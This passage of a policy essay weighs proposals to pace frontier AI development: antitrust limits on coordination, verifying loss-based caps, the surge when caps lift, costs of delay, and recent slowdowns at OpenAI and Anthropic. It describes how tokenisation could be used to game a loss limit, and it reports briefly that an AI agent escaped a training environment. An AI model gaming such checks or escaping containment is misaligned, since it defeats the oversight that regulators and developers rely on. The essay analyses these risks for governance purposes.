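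Competition law makes coordination difficult even among American companies, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They are right that developers don't need an exemption for everything. Pachocki and Kaplan published their losses without one, and any company can slow down by itself. A legal limit on every developer would also make a private agreement unnecessary, so the need for an exemption is mainly a problem for voluntary pacing.

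### Verification and gaming

A limit is of little use if each company checks its own compliance. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier. It also notes that each developer measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. A loss of 0.80 at one company may represent a more capable model than 0.75 at another.

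A model's loss also depends on how its software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 200. Loss is the average per token, so it is 0.80 if the software divides the file into 250 tokens and 1.00 if it divides it into 200 longer ones. A company could therefore use longer tokens to appear to stay above a minimum loss without making its model any weaker. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but other changes to the training data or the test format would still move the score. An outside body could make models comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret file, though a single small file could still give a misleading result.

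Embedded evaluators would help with verification because they could see how a company produced its figures. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to banking supervisors, whose findings matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic, and its access depends on the company's continued consent. Evaluators can still make a broken promise public, which gives a company that wants to sell shares some reason to keep its promises. The draft SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by sending in government staff.

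### When a limit lifts

Progress that a limit holds back may arrive all at once when the limit ends. For example, a two-year cap might reduce measured growth from 14 points a year to seven while researchers keep improving their methods and companies keep buying chips. When the cap ends, a developer might gain the missing 14 points in a single model. Responders would have had two years to prepare, but no experience with the models in between. Their safeguards could therefore fail in ways that a more gradual rise would have revealed.

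A series of small steps would reduce this risk, as Altman and Brockman's evolving limits are meant to do. Each step would release only part of the accumulated progress, and evaluators could examine the result before the next one. The value of a delay also depends on how developers use it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, because current models give researchers so much to study. The delay would achieve much less if companies used it to prepare a larger training run, which a limit only on finished models would allow.

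### Who gains and who loses

Karpf (2026) also objects to who is making the proposals, arguing that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei didn't consider the danger serious enough to delay the sale. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists similar criticisms of the employees' statement, including that the industry was asking the US government to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

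The criticism is a good reason not to let developers write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. Whether pacing favours established companies depends on its design. Costly audits may keep newcomers out because rich companies can more easily afford them, whereas a cap on the most capable models holds back the leaders while others catch up. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and his argument supports stronger public regulation.

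Delay also harms people who have no stake in any AI company. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and pacing delays the cure by six weeks, about 11,500 more people die. But the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it also lowered the chance of a ten-million-death catastrophe by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate the reduction that precisely. Medical research doesn't always need the next model, though, so a well-designed limit might delay fewer cures than this comparison assumes.

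### Has any developer slowed down?

Both leading American developers have slowed some of their work. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development by early September after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman and Brockman say the company stopped training and testing its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. These slowdowns were responses to incidents rather than part of an agreed plan, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

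Anthropic's slowdown is closer to pacing because the company decided on it in advance. In addition to the 14-day wait, the company is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. At 14 points a year, six weeks equals 1.6 points, less than a third of the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected serious harm to the business.

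These pauses haven't yet produced a visible slowdown at the frontier. The November models beat the trend even after OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic's delay can only affect a model that doesn't exist yet. The delay may have little effect even on that model if the company spends the six weeks improving its training methods. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic can check how the company uses that time.
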